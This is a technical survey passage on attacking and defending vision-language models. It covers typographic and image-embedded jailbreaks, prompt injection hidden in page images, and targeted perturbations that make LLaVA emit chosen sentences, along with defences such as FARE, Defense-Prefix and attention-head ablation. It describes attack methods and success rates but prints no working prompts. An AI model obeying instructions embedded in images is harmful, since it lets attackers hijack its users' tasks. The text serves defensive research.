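Font size alone predicts attack success about as well as embedding distance does. Replacing the distance with 1 divided by the font size gives correlations of −0.83 for GPT-4o, −0.76 for Claude, −0.79 for Mistral and −0.88 for Qwen3-VL-4B. These are stronger than JinaCLIP's correlations for all four models and somewhat weaker than Qwen3-VL-Embedding's. When only font size varies, a tester who made the images already knows it, so computing an embedding adds little.

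### Blur, noise and rotation

An embedding could be more useful when the font size stays the same and the image quality changes. Across the ten image conditions, JinaCLIP's four correlations with success were between −0.72 and −0.89. The worst images again have a large influence. When two conditions are excluded (heavy blur, and a combination of blur, noise and low contrast), the correlations weaken to between −0.51 and −0.70. All four stay negative, as expected, but none is significant with only eight points.

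Individual conditions show where the ranking fails:

| Condition | JinaCLIP distance | GPT-4o | Claude | Mistral | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.078 | 5.1% | 16.6% | 74.4% | 41.8% |
| Plain image | 1.110 | 6.0% | 18.0% | 74.5% | 43.4% |
| Inverted colours | 1.144 | 5.4% | 17.4% | 74.0% | 43.5% |
| Rotated by 30° | 1.150 | 6.1% | 8.3% | 37.7% | 24.9% |
| Moderate blur | 1.162 | 5.5% | 14.9% | 73.5% | 38.3% |
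| Heavy blur | 1.244 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 26.7% | 25.2% |

Noise brought the images closer to their text but did not raise attack success on any model. Inverted colours, rotation and moderate blur gave similar distances, but only rotation halved Mistral's success rate. Rotation also halved Claude's, although the paper's discussion describes Claude as relatively stable under it.

Attack success can also differ at the same distance, depending on how the text was degraded. Plain text at 8 pixels has a JinaCLIP distance of 1.242, almost the same as that of heavily blurred text at 20 pixels. Mistral complied with 67.9% of the prompts in the small font and 26.7% of the blurred ones. A tester who excluded everything beyond a distance of 1.24 would lose many working attacks along with the unreadable images.

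### Reading a request and acting on it

These attacks need legible text, but a model that has read a harmful request may still refuse it. The same study shows this by comparing different types of prompt, all in images with 20-pixel text. GPTFuzz varies existing jailbreak templates, GCG adds a computed string of characters, and TAP has a language model rewrite the request. The remaining prompts are other jailbreaks.

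| Type of prompt | JinaCLIP distance | GPT-4o, typed text | GPT-4o, image | Claude, image | Mistral, image | Qwen3-VL-4B, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 1.07 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
| GCG | 1.09 | 76.4% | 4.9% | 11.4% | 74.7% | 72.9% |
| TAP | 1.12 | 71.2% | 38.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| Other jailbreaks | 1.13 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 21.0% | 73.7% | 37.5% |

GPTFuzz prompts had the lowest distance but never succeeded on GPT-4o as images, while TAP prompts succeeded more than a third of the time at a larger distance. With only 62 GPTFuzz prompts, the true success rate could be as high as about 5%, which is still far below TAP's. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest that shorter, more structured prompts have smaller distances. If so, part of the difference between types reflects the form of the prompt and has little to do with risk.

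The distance cannot rank victim models either, because its calculation does not involve them. On the same 20-pixel images, the success rate was 7.7% for GPT-4o and 73.8% for Mistral.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* that models can read commands without obeying them. They hid commands in documents, turned the documents into page images, and asked models questions about them. In separate runs, they asked the models to copy out the hidden command. When the command was to add a marker to the answer, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite copied it correctly 91% of the time but obeyed it only 38% of the time. GPT-5-nano copied it correctly 52% of the time and never obeyed it. When the user gave permission to follow the commands, Gemini obeyed all of them on unchanged pages. Any distance between page and text would have been the same with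 or without permission.

Whether a model follows an instruction in an image also depends on competing instructions. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found that six models followed almost every harmless instruction they received alone, whether typed or in an image. When a typed instruction contradicted one in an image, the models followed the typed one 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image.

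The Cisco group behind the original study has since altered images to change the embedding distance directly, and reports better readability and fewer refusals. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation is, but the alterations may also have affected the models in other ways.

### Three measures of similarity

Embedding distance is easy to confuse with two other measures that testers may compute with the same encoder.

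| Measure | What the tester compares | Relation to attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance | an image of the attack text, and that text | very large distances usually mean unreadable text and low success |
| Word-image similarity | the clean picture, and a possible attack text | higher similarity goes with higher success |
| Surrogate similarity | a picture with a pixel perturbation, and the target image | the method with the highest similarity transferred worst |

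Wang and colleagues matched words to pictures using word-image similarity, which contains no information about legibility. Embedding distance can help detect unreadable letters, but it cannot show whether another word would have suited the picture better.

High similarity on a surrogate model may only reflect the overfitting that Li and colleagues found. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not optimise their images against JinaCLIP or Qwen3-VL-Embedding. If an attacker did, a small distance would no longer be good evidence that another model can read the text.

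### Using the distance to screen images

The formula requires the attack's text, which a defender, unlike a tester, does not have. On Cisco's blog, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest that closeness to known prompt injections could help flag risky images. The published experiments do not test this, since they compare each image only with its own prompt. An attack with new wording may be far from every known example.

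Alternatively, the defender could extract the words with text-recognition software and check them directly with a text filter. Measuring the image's distance from those words would then add only an estimate of how clearly another model could read them, which might help to decide which images need a slower check.

The study also has no harmless images, so it cannot provide a false-alarm rate. *MPIDetector* (2026) describes this gap as common in prompt-injection benchmarks. It matters here because a clearly printed invoice may be as close to its own text as a clearly printed attack is to its text.

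With a collection of harmless images, the defender can choose a threshold τ for which

P( d < τ | harmless image ) ≤ α

where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, set a threshold this way for a different signal, the variation in edge strength across a screenshot, with α at 5%. Their full detector, which also searches for suspicious phrases, flagged 4% of harmless pictures from web pages and 14% of harmless screenshots. The defender should therefore check each kind of image separately.

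Even a 5% false-alarm rate may be too high. If 10 of 10,000 images contain an attack and the screen catches six of them, it would also flag about 500 harmless images, or 83 for every attack it catches. False alarms also accumulate when a page has several parts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *WAInjectBench* that a 2.5% false-alarm rate per piece of text becomes 15.5% per page, given an average of 6.7 pieces per page and independent errors.

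Existing detectors that use CLIP embeddings have performed poorly. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on image embeddings and measured an area under the curve of 0.652, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *WAInjectBench*, a similar classifier caught 2.9% of malicious images with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Neither classifier measures the distance from an image to a text, so these results do not rule out the proposed signal.

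To validate a screen based on embedding distance, a defender needs attack images and harmless images with the same fonts, layouts and image quality. The test should score individual images, report results separately for legible text, and use the victim model that the screen will protect. It should also include attackers who know about the screen. *WAInjectBench* reworded attacks to remove explicit instructions, and the detection rate of one text-based detector fell from 70% to 36%. The defender should also compare the distance with the confidence score that text-recognition software already provides. If that score ranks the images equally well, there is no reason to add an embedding model.

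## Training the encoder to resist perturbations

The white-box attacks described earlier reduce an undefended CLIP's accuracy to almost zero at a budget of 4/255. One remedy is adversarial fine-tuning, in which a developer takes the finished encoder and trains it further on images attacked during the training itself. Each batch of images goes through two steps:

1. The inner attack keeps the weights fixed and runs a few steps of PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss as much as possible within the budget.
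2. The outer update keeps those perturbations fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

As a formula, with θ for the image encoder's weights:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ) ]

The attack has to run again for every batch, because perturbations that worked against the old weights may not work against the new ones. The methods below differ mainly in the loss L.

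### Class names as the target

Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced TeCoA, the first method for training CLIP's image encoder to resist perturbations, in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022). Its loss is −log p(y), where p(y) is the zero-shot probability of the correct class for the attacked image. The text encoder stays frozen, so training moves the embeddings of attacked images towards the fixed embeddings of their correct class names. TeCoA raised accuracy on attacked images by an average of over 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

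In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses of this loss. It uses only the class names of the training dataset, so it does nothing to preserve an image's similarity to other text. It also depends only on the embedding's direction. Doubling every number in an embedding leaves all its cosine similarities unchanged, but an LVLM that takes the raw numbers would receive values twice as large as those it was trained on.

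PMG-AFT addresses the first weakness by adding a pull towards the original model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, use the loss

L = −log p(y | x+δ) + α · KL( p(x+δ), p₀(x+δ) ) + β · KL( p(x+δ), p(x) )

Here p stands for the class probabilities from the encoder being trained and p₀ for those from the original CLIP. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Both weights, α and β, are 1. The second term keeps the encoder close to the original CLIP, and the third makes its predictions for attacked and clean images agree.

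They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and tested it on that dataset and 15 others. The table gives average accuracy, with attacks at 1/255. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks that need no manual tuning.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 60.0% | 17.4% | 1.7% |
| TeCoA | 47.0% | 27.0% | 10.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 55.7% | 32.0% | 17.9% |

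Adding only the pull towards the original model raised clean accuracy to 58.3%, recovering most of the clean accuracy lost with TeCoA, but raised robust accuracy by only 1.5 points. Adding the third term as well raised robust accuracy by another 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points.

The original model also receives the attacked image. The two models are identical at the start of training, so an image that fools one also fools the other, and the second term then rewards agreement with a wrong answer.

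### FARE: keeping the original embedding

Schlarmann and colleagues use the original encoder's output for the clean image as the target instead. Their method, FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), minimises

L(x) = max over |δ| ≤ ε of ‖ f(x+δ) − f₀(x) ‖²

where f is the encoder in training and f₀ is the original. The target comes from the original image encoder, so training requires neither labels nor a text encoder, and any collection of images will do. A perturbation of zero is also within the budget, so the loss can never be smaller than ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖². Reducing it therefore keeps clean embeddings in place too, in both direction and length.

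A theorem in the same paper limits how much this can disturb comparisons with text. For any image x and any text t,

| cos( f(x), g(t) ) − cos( f₀(x), g(t) ) | ≤ 2 ‖ f(x) − f₀(x) ‖ / max( ‖f(x)‖, ‖f₀(x)‖ )

This holds because the cosine similarity can change by at most the distance between the two image embeddings, each scaled to length 1, and the right-hand side is an upper limit on that distance.

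If an embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.1 without making it shorter, its similarity to any text can change by at most 0.02. In the earlier example, "dog" led "cat" by 0.05, so "dog" would still lead by at least 0.01. If fine-tuning moved the embedding by 0.25, each similarity could change by 0.05, and the theorem would no longer guarantee the label.

The same reasoning works for an attacked image if f(x+δ) replaces f(x). However, the theorem does not establish how close training brings the two embeddings, so FARE's robustness has to be measured experimentally. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and a low loss on training images does not ensure a low loss on new ones.

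The close match to the original encoder also explains why FARE can replace CLIP inside an existing LVLM. The projector and language model were trained on the original encoder's outputs, and FARE's outputs are similar enough that neither needs retraining. However, the loss applies to the embedding that CLIP compares with text, while LLaVA uses patch embeddings. The theorem does not cover patch embeddings, so only tests can show that the replacement works.

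### Clean and robust accuracy side by side

Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet with TeCoA and FARE, using ten PGD steps per batch. FARE's two passes through the dataset took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. The superscript in a model's name gives the maximum perturbation used in training, which was 2/255 for FARE² and 4/255 for FARE⁴.

The classification columns average results over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The LLaVA columns average two captioning scores and two question-answering accuracies, so they are not percentages.

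| Encoder | Classification, clean | at 2/255 | at 4/255 | LLaVA-1.5, clean | at 2/255 | at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA² | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE² | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

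FARE's clearest advantage over TeCoA is on clean images, where it scores about 7 points higher in classification and nearly 10 points higher in LLaVA. Its classification robustness is similar to TeCoA's, except at 4/255, where FARE² is less robust.

FARE⁴'s half-point lead over TeCoA⁴ at 4/255 comes from PCAM, a medical dataset with two classes. FARE⁴'s accuracy on PCAM is about 50% with or without an attack, which is no better than guessing. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

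Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, compare all three methods on the smaller ViT-B/32, using ten-step PGD and 12 datasets.

| Budget | Original CLIP | TeCoA | PMG-AFT | FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 66.5% | 43.2% | 45.7% | 54.4% |
| 1/255 | 3.4% | 26.4% | 30.7% | 22.8% |
| 4/255 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

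FARE again keeps the most clean accuracy but has the lowest robust accuracy of the three. Such rankings depend on each method's setup. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses two training regimes from earlier work: two PGD steps at 1/255 and ten at 2/255. Models from different regimes are not directly comparable. *AGFT* (2026) notes that PMG-AFT's default settings come from a smaller dataset and may not suit ImageNet.

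None of the three offers useful protection against a white-box attack at 16/255, the usual budget in transfer studies.

### What LLaVA gains

The swapped encoder works best against attacks that need one exact output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, including one with a website link, on 25 images each. They used 10,000 steps of APGD, a form of PGD with an adaptive step size. At 4/255, the attack always succeeded with the original CLIP, but it succeeded only 3 times in 150 with FARE² and never with FARE⁴. Even 150 failures in a row are consistent with a true success rate of about 2%. The attack was much weaker with only 500 steps, so a short test would have overstated any model's resistance.

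Perturbations computed on the original CLIP at 4/255 also failed to transfer. Images made by attacking another LVLM, OpenFlamingo, cut LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5 with the original encoder but left it at 115.9 with FARE². The test covers only attackers who don't know the encoder was replaced. The robust encoders are public, so an attacker who knows could download one and use it as the surrogate.

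The evidence on jailbreaks is more limited. With an image perturbed at 16/255, LLaVA complied with 24 of 40 harmful prompts when it used CLIP and 15 when it used FARE⁴. On clean images, the counts were 12 and 13. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary because stronger jailbreaks may exist.

### The price on clean images

An average hides where the losses fall. These are clean scores from the same study.

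| Task | CLIP | FARE² | FARE⁴ | TeCoA⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 99.3% | 98.5% | 96.0% | 93.4% |
| Cat and dog breeds | 93.2% | 91.1% | 87.1% | 76.1% |
| Car models | 77.9% | 70.5% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| Aircraft models | 31.8% | 26.7% | 22.0% | 11.8% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 62.6% | 25.4% | 18.3% | 22.5% |
| Questions about text in images, LLaVA | 37.1% | 31.9% | 27.6% | 20.7% |

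The encoder remains accurate on broad categories but loses accuracy on tasks that depend on small differences, probably because training teaches it to ignore faint patterns, some of which carry information about details such as a car's grille or the texture of a field. Satellite images are also very different from anything in ImageNet, so the encoder had little chance to relearn them.

LLaVA also reports more objects that are not in the image when it uses the FARE encoders. Its score on POPE, a test of such hallucinations, fell from 84.5 with CLIP to 80.8 with FARE² and 76.3 with FARE⁴.

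### The text encoder

These methods leave the text encoder unprotected, which matters wherever an attacker can edit a caption or search query. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, apply FARE's idea to text with a method called LEAF. Its loss is

L(t) = max over t′ within k edits of t of ‖ g(t′) − g₀(t) ‖²

where g₀ is the original text encoder and an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Pixels change smoothly but characters do not, so PGD cannot run the inner attack. LEAF instead puts a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and then tries 50 random characters there. This took 3.2 seconds per batch of 128 sentences, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for an established attack, and left the trained model almost as robust.

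LEAF rejects edits that create new English words, such as changing "cat" to "car", because the encoder should not learn to treat the two as equal. Without this rule, training the text encoder lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 65.5%.

In the ViT-L/14 results, each encoder protects only against attacks on its own type of input. The image attack has a budget of 2/255, and the text attack changes one character in a news item that the model must classify.

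| Robust encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | News, clean | News, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 76.4% | 0.0% | 74.4% | 44.7% |
| image only | 74.7% | 47.6% | 78.7% | 44.5% |
| text only | 73.4% | 0.0% | 73.9% | 60.1% |
| both | 72.6% | 46.0% | 78.0% | 63.2% |

In image search, a two-character change to the query cut the share of correct first results from 49.1% to 30.7% with the original encoders. With both robust encoders, the share fell from 48.7% to 40.2%.

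Abad Rocamora and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that optimise image and text together. Such attacks matter because their effects can add up. If an image attack and a text attack each lower the similarity of a matching pair by 0.03, together they may overcome a lead of 0.05 that neither could overcome alone. LEAF also excludes whole-word replacements, because they often change the meaning. These tests therefore do not cover the retrieval attacks described earlier, which combine a perturbed image with a replaced word.

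### Adversarial training from the start

Fine-tuning on ImageNet covers a narrow range of images. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) instead attacked the images throughout CLIP's training. The resulting encoder, ΔCLIP, learned to match captions to attacked images from DataComp-1B, a large web collection. Training began with small images and two PGD steps at 4/255, and finished with 336-pixel images and four steps at 8/255. It used about 5.8 billion samples, over 2,000 times as many as FARE, and took a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

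Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA⁴ and 35.4% for FARE⁴. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to the original CLIP's. On car models it scored 88.0% under attack, while the other two scored below 13%. It was still weak on satellite images, scoring 37.8% on clean images and 5.0% under attack.

Wang, Xie and colleagues then added a second defence during LLaVA's own training. They perturbed each image to make the language model predict the wrong next word, and trained the whole system to predict the right one. The table gives caption scores on MSCOCO and accuracy on questions about text in images.

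| LLaVA with | Captions, clean | at 4/255 | at 8/255 | Text questions, clean | at 4/255 | at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 37.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 26.2% | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 42.7% | 29.8% | 17.7% |
| ΔCLIP and second defence | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 38.2% | 32.4% | 22.5% |

These gains are large, but they may not be due to adversarial pre-training alone, because ΔCLIP is also a bigger network than the others, takes larger images and learned from different data. Its apparent lead on clean text questions disappeared when the original CLIP also used 336-pixel images and scored 46.1%, compared with 45.1% for ΔCLIP.

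The second defence mainly helps at larger perturbation budgets. In targeted attacks at 16/255, LLaVA produced the attacker's sentence in 65% of trials with FARE⁴, 27% with TeCoA⁴ and 3% with ΔCLIP and the second defence. Each figure comes from only 60 trials. The second defence depends on ΔCLIP, because the same training on top of an ordinary CLIP made the model collapse.

The perturbations used to attack the doubly defended model at 16/255 also looked different, with parts of the target sentence visible as writing. Drawing the words seems to be one of the remaining ways to change the output once faint patterns stop working.

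Later work aims to use less compute. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes an existing CLIP on attacked web images paired with their captions. Other projects train the LVLM, and one of these, *AdPO* (2025), uses preference optimisation, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers.

### Guarantees from random noise

All the figures so far show only that particular attacks failed. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies every copy and returns the most frequent label. Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, apply it to CLIP. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label has a probability of at least p, above one half, then no perturbation with a total length below

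R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, and the length is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes.

This guarantee covers only very small changes when they are spread across the whole image. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.58. Changing all 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image by 4/255 gives a perturbation of length 6.1, more than ten times R. If every value changes by the same amount, the largest change the guarantee covers is 0.58 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.38/255.

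Taking more samples helps little. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, the guarantee at 99.9% confidence would reach only 0.63/255. Nirala and colleagues likewise describe certificates for other kinds of perturbation limit as too small to be useful.

The sampling is also slow because each certificate may need hundreds of thousands of passes through the encoder. Nirala and colleagues saved the embeddings of the noisy copies and reused them when the user changed the labels, which made computing new certificates on ImageNet 46 times faster.

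Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, certify the embedding instead of the label. Their smoothed encoder averages the embeddings of noisy copies. Let c be the average cosine similarity between the noisy and clean embeddings, and S = (1 + c)/2. For any perturbation of length at most r, the similarity between the smoothed embedding of the attacked image and the original clean embedding is at least

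2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − r/σ ) − 1

as long as Φ⁻¹(S) exceeds r/σ. A denoiser in front of the encoder and a small correcting network behind it raise S, so the LVLM itself needs no retraining.

With σ = 0.25 and c = 0.9, the similarity stays above 0.5 for perturbations up to length 0.24. A similarity of 0.5 still allows the embedding to turn by 60 degrees. In the earlier example, the label switched when the angles to "dog" and "cat" changed by less than 3 degrees, so a useful certificate for classification would need a much higher bound. For an LVLM, a bound on the embedding doesn't guarantee the wording of the answer.

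Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, certify a simpler property of the answer, such as whether it is harmful. This requires a second classifier with a known limit on its error rate. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) certifies against changes of meaning within the embedding space rather than altered pixels.

### Which attacks the defences have faced

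A white-box attack on the new weights of an adversarially trained encoder is already adaptive, because there is no separate defence to get around. The attack still has to be strong enough to test the encoder's robustness.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran all of AutoAttack, but only at a budget of 1/255. The classification results for FARE and ΔCLIP come from the suite's first two attacks, with 100 steps each and budgets up to 4/255. LEAF's image tests use the same two attacks at 2/255. These tests omit Square, an attack in the suite that uses no gradients and can therefore reveal weaknesses that misleading gradients hide. Malik and colleagues compared the three fine-tuning methods using only ten-step PGD.

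PMG-AFT's accuracy fell by 14 points when AutoAttack replaced PGD, the attack used in training. The accuracy of the original CLIP, which had never been trained on attacked images, fell by almost 16 points. Both scores fell because the PGD test was weak. If PMG-AFT had overfitted to PGD, its accuracy would have fallen much more than CLIP's.

### When to retrain, and at which budget

Retraining makes sense when the operator controls the encoder and an attacker can obtain its weights or those of a closely related encoder. If LLaVA or a similar model uses the original CLIP unchanged, a tester can try a published FARE encoder in an afternoon. If the developer has trained the encoder further, the published version will not match it, and Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the LVLM's own encoder instead. Operators who cannot change the weights need a test-time defence.

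The averages for ViT-L/14 allow a rough calculation of when the price is worth paying. Let q be the share of images under attack. At 2/255, FARE² gains 43.1 points on attacked images and loses 6.1 on clean ones, so it raises overall accuracy if

43.1 q > 6.1 (1 − q)

which requires q to exceed 12%. Few systems face that many attacks. But if a mistake on an attacked image does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, one attack in about 700 images is enough. For FARE⁴ against attacks at 4/255, the corresponding thresholds are 27% and one in about 270.

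The perturbation size used in training should match the largest perturbation that the operator realistically needs to resist. Moving from FARE² to FARE⁴ lowers clean accuracy by 5.9 points. It raises accuracy under attack by 2.8 points at 2/255 and 11.9 points at 4/255, so it is hard to justify if only the smaller attacks matter. For attacks at 8/255, LLaVA does much better with ΔCLIP than with FARE⁴ or TeCoA⁴. At 16/255, targeted attacks succeeded more often with ΔCLIP alone than with TeCoA⁴, so an operator who expects perturbations that large needs the second defence as well.

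Before deployment, a tester should compare the old and new encoders on the operator's own clean images, especially those from the most similar categories and those with the smallest text. The PCAM result suggests that a tester measuring robust accuracy should also check whether the model gives every image the same answer.

Overfitting to the training images is harder to spot, because the benchmark may share their categories. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tested PMG-AFT after training on ImageNet. At 1/255, it scored 39.4% on ImageNet itself, against 31.2% for the encoder trained on web captions. On four related datasets, which include sketches and unusual photographs of familiar objects, it averaged 19.7% against 20.6%. The disappearance of its lead suggests that the encoder has partly overfitted to ImageNet. The final test should therefore use images from a source that played no part in the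 fine-tuning, with AutoAttack at the training budget and at twice that budget.

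## Stopping written words from overriding the picture

Adversarial fine-tuning trains an encoder to withstand small changes to each pixel, such as 4 units out of 255. Black letters on a white note can change a pixel by all 255 units, about 64 times as much, so this training does not cover them. FARE also preserves the encoder's weakness to written words, because it trains the new encoder to match the original's embeddings. If the original places an apple with an "iPod" note near "iPod", the new encoder learns to do the same.

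A defence against typographic attacks has to preserve a model's ability to recognise objects and to read text when the user wants it read. These goals can conflict on a single image. If a dog is wearing a note with the word "cat" on it, the right answer is "dog" when the user asks about the animal and "cat" when the user asks about the note. The vision encoder usually processes the image without the question, so a defence inside the encoder has to favour one answer for all users. A defence that acts on the labels, or on each question separately, can avoid that choice.

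### Correcting the embedding or the weights

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling Visual and Written Concepts in CLIP*, leave both encoders unchanged and multiply their embeddings by a learned matrix. This projection is meant to separate what a thing looks like from how its name is spelled. They trained the projection for ViT-B/32 on ImageNet and 182,329 English words.

PAINT, which Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the encoder's weights instead. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the encoder on images with misleading words, then mixes the two sets of weights:

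θ = (1 − α) · θ(original) + α · θ(fine-tuned)

A small α keeps the result close to the original encoder and so limits the damage to its other abilities.

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, compared both methods on OpenAI's ViT-B/32. The projection raised average accuracy on three sets of real-world attack images from 46.8% to 63.6%, but lowered accuracy on ten ordinary datasets from 61.6% to 49.5%. PAINT, with α at 0.35, lost only 1.9 points on the ordinary datasets. It raised accuracy on images with digitally printed words from 34.6% to 49.9%, the largest gain of any method tested. It reached only 55.0% on the real-world images, possibly because its fine-tuning images also had digitally printed words.

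Both methods change the image embeddings. The owner of an image search system can multiply the stored embeddings by the projection matrix, but has to process every picture again to use PAINT.

### A learned word before each class name

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, changes only the text prompt. It turns "a photo of a dog" into "a photo of a [DP] dog", where [DP] is an invented word. Training adjusts the vector that represents this word and nothing else in CLIP. The aim is for "[DP] mouse" to match pictures of mice but not pictures of the word "mouse".

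Each training example consists of an image x, its correct label y, and a copy x̄ with a wrong class name printed on it. Write p for the class probabilities without the prefix and q for those with it. The loss is

L = −log q(y | x̄) + λ · KL( p(x) ‖ q(x) )

with λ set to 3. The first term, the defence loss, rewards the correct label on the attacked copy. The second, the identity loss, keeps the answers on the clean image close to those without the prefix. Dropping the identity loss lowered clean accuracy from 60.9% to 55.4%. Using three invented words instead of one lowered it to 47.3% and removed nearly all of the protection.

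Defense-Prefix raised accuracy on the real-world attacks from 46.8% to 64.5%, slightly more than the projection did, and lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points. Stored image embeddings remain valid, and the operator can leave out the prefix when a user wants the model to read text.

The method also works in RegionCLIP, an object detector that uses a further-trained CLIP image encoder. When Azuma and Matsui supplied the correct boxes around objects, the prefix raised the detection score on attacked pictures from 25.0 to 41.0, compared with 65.5 on clean ones. When the detector had to find the boxes itself, the score rose only from 11.0 to 14.4.

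However, the written word still shifts the image's embedding, so the prefix can't help a system that compares images with each other or passes image features to a language model.

### The attention heads that carry text

Most CLIP image encoders are vision transformers, which process the image's patches together with an extra element, the class token, whose final value becomes the embedding of the whole image. In each layer, several attention heads each add a weighted mix of the patches' contents to the class token. Written words can reach the embedding only through these heads, so switching off the heads that carry them should block them.

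In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the class token after each layer to track what information it held. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the added word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, a classifier could identify the word more than 99% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, they added text to the bottom two rows of patches in 10,000 photographs and computed a score for each head:

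text attention = average of ( attention on the text patches / attention on all patches )

With 14 rows of patches, as in ViT-B/16, a head without any preference would score about 0.14. A few heads scored far higher, all of them in the second half of the network. Dyslexify works through the heads from the highest score down:

1. Switch the head off, so that it adds nothing to the class token.
2. Measure accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, both with and without printed wrong labels.
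3. If accuracy on the attacked images has not improved, switch the head back on and go to the next one.
4. If it has improved, keep the head off, unless the total loss on clean images has reached one percentage point. In that case, switch it back on and stop.
5. Stop as well after ten heads in a row without an improvement.

The procedure switched off between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads in five OpenCLIP models. Accuracy on real-world attacks rose by 9 to 31 points, and clean ImageNet-100 accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +0.6 points.

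Turning off the chosen heads also worked on a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. Adding misleading labels to melanoma images cut that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the heads off, it scored 81.4% on the attacked images and 84.4% on the clean ones.

### Finding the heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images because it checks accuracy after every step. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, published in July, choose heads without measuring accuracy. They draw random directions in the space of a head's outputs and calculate which patches push the output along each one. If patch j has attention weight aⱼ and its content has a component vⱼ in the chosen direction, its attribution is

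aⱼ · ( vⱼ − Σₖ aₖvₖ )

This is positive when more attention to the patch would move the output further in that direction. Liu and colleagues add words at the edges of unlabelled images, keep the positive attributions, and average them separately over the text patches (A) and the remaining patches (B). The head's text attribution score is the average of

A / (A + B)

over all the images and directions. A score of 0.5 means no preference. By default, the method suppresses heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average for their layer, by making the class token attend only to itself in those heads. Choosing the heads took 1,280 images and between 8 and 46 seconds per model on one graphics processor.

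The paper explains the use of random directions by comparing it to a lottery. If one direction in 100 isolates written text, for instance, 459 draws give a 99% chance of finding at least one. But the score averages over all the directions, not just those that isolate text, so the high chance of finding one does not explain why the method works. It may work because a head that attends mostly to text gets a high score in almost any direction.

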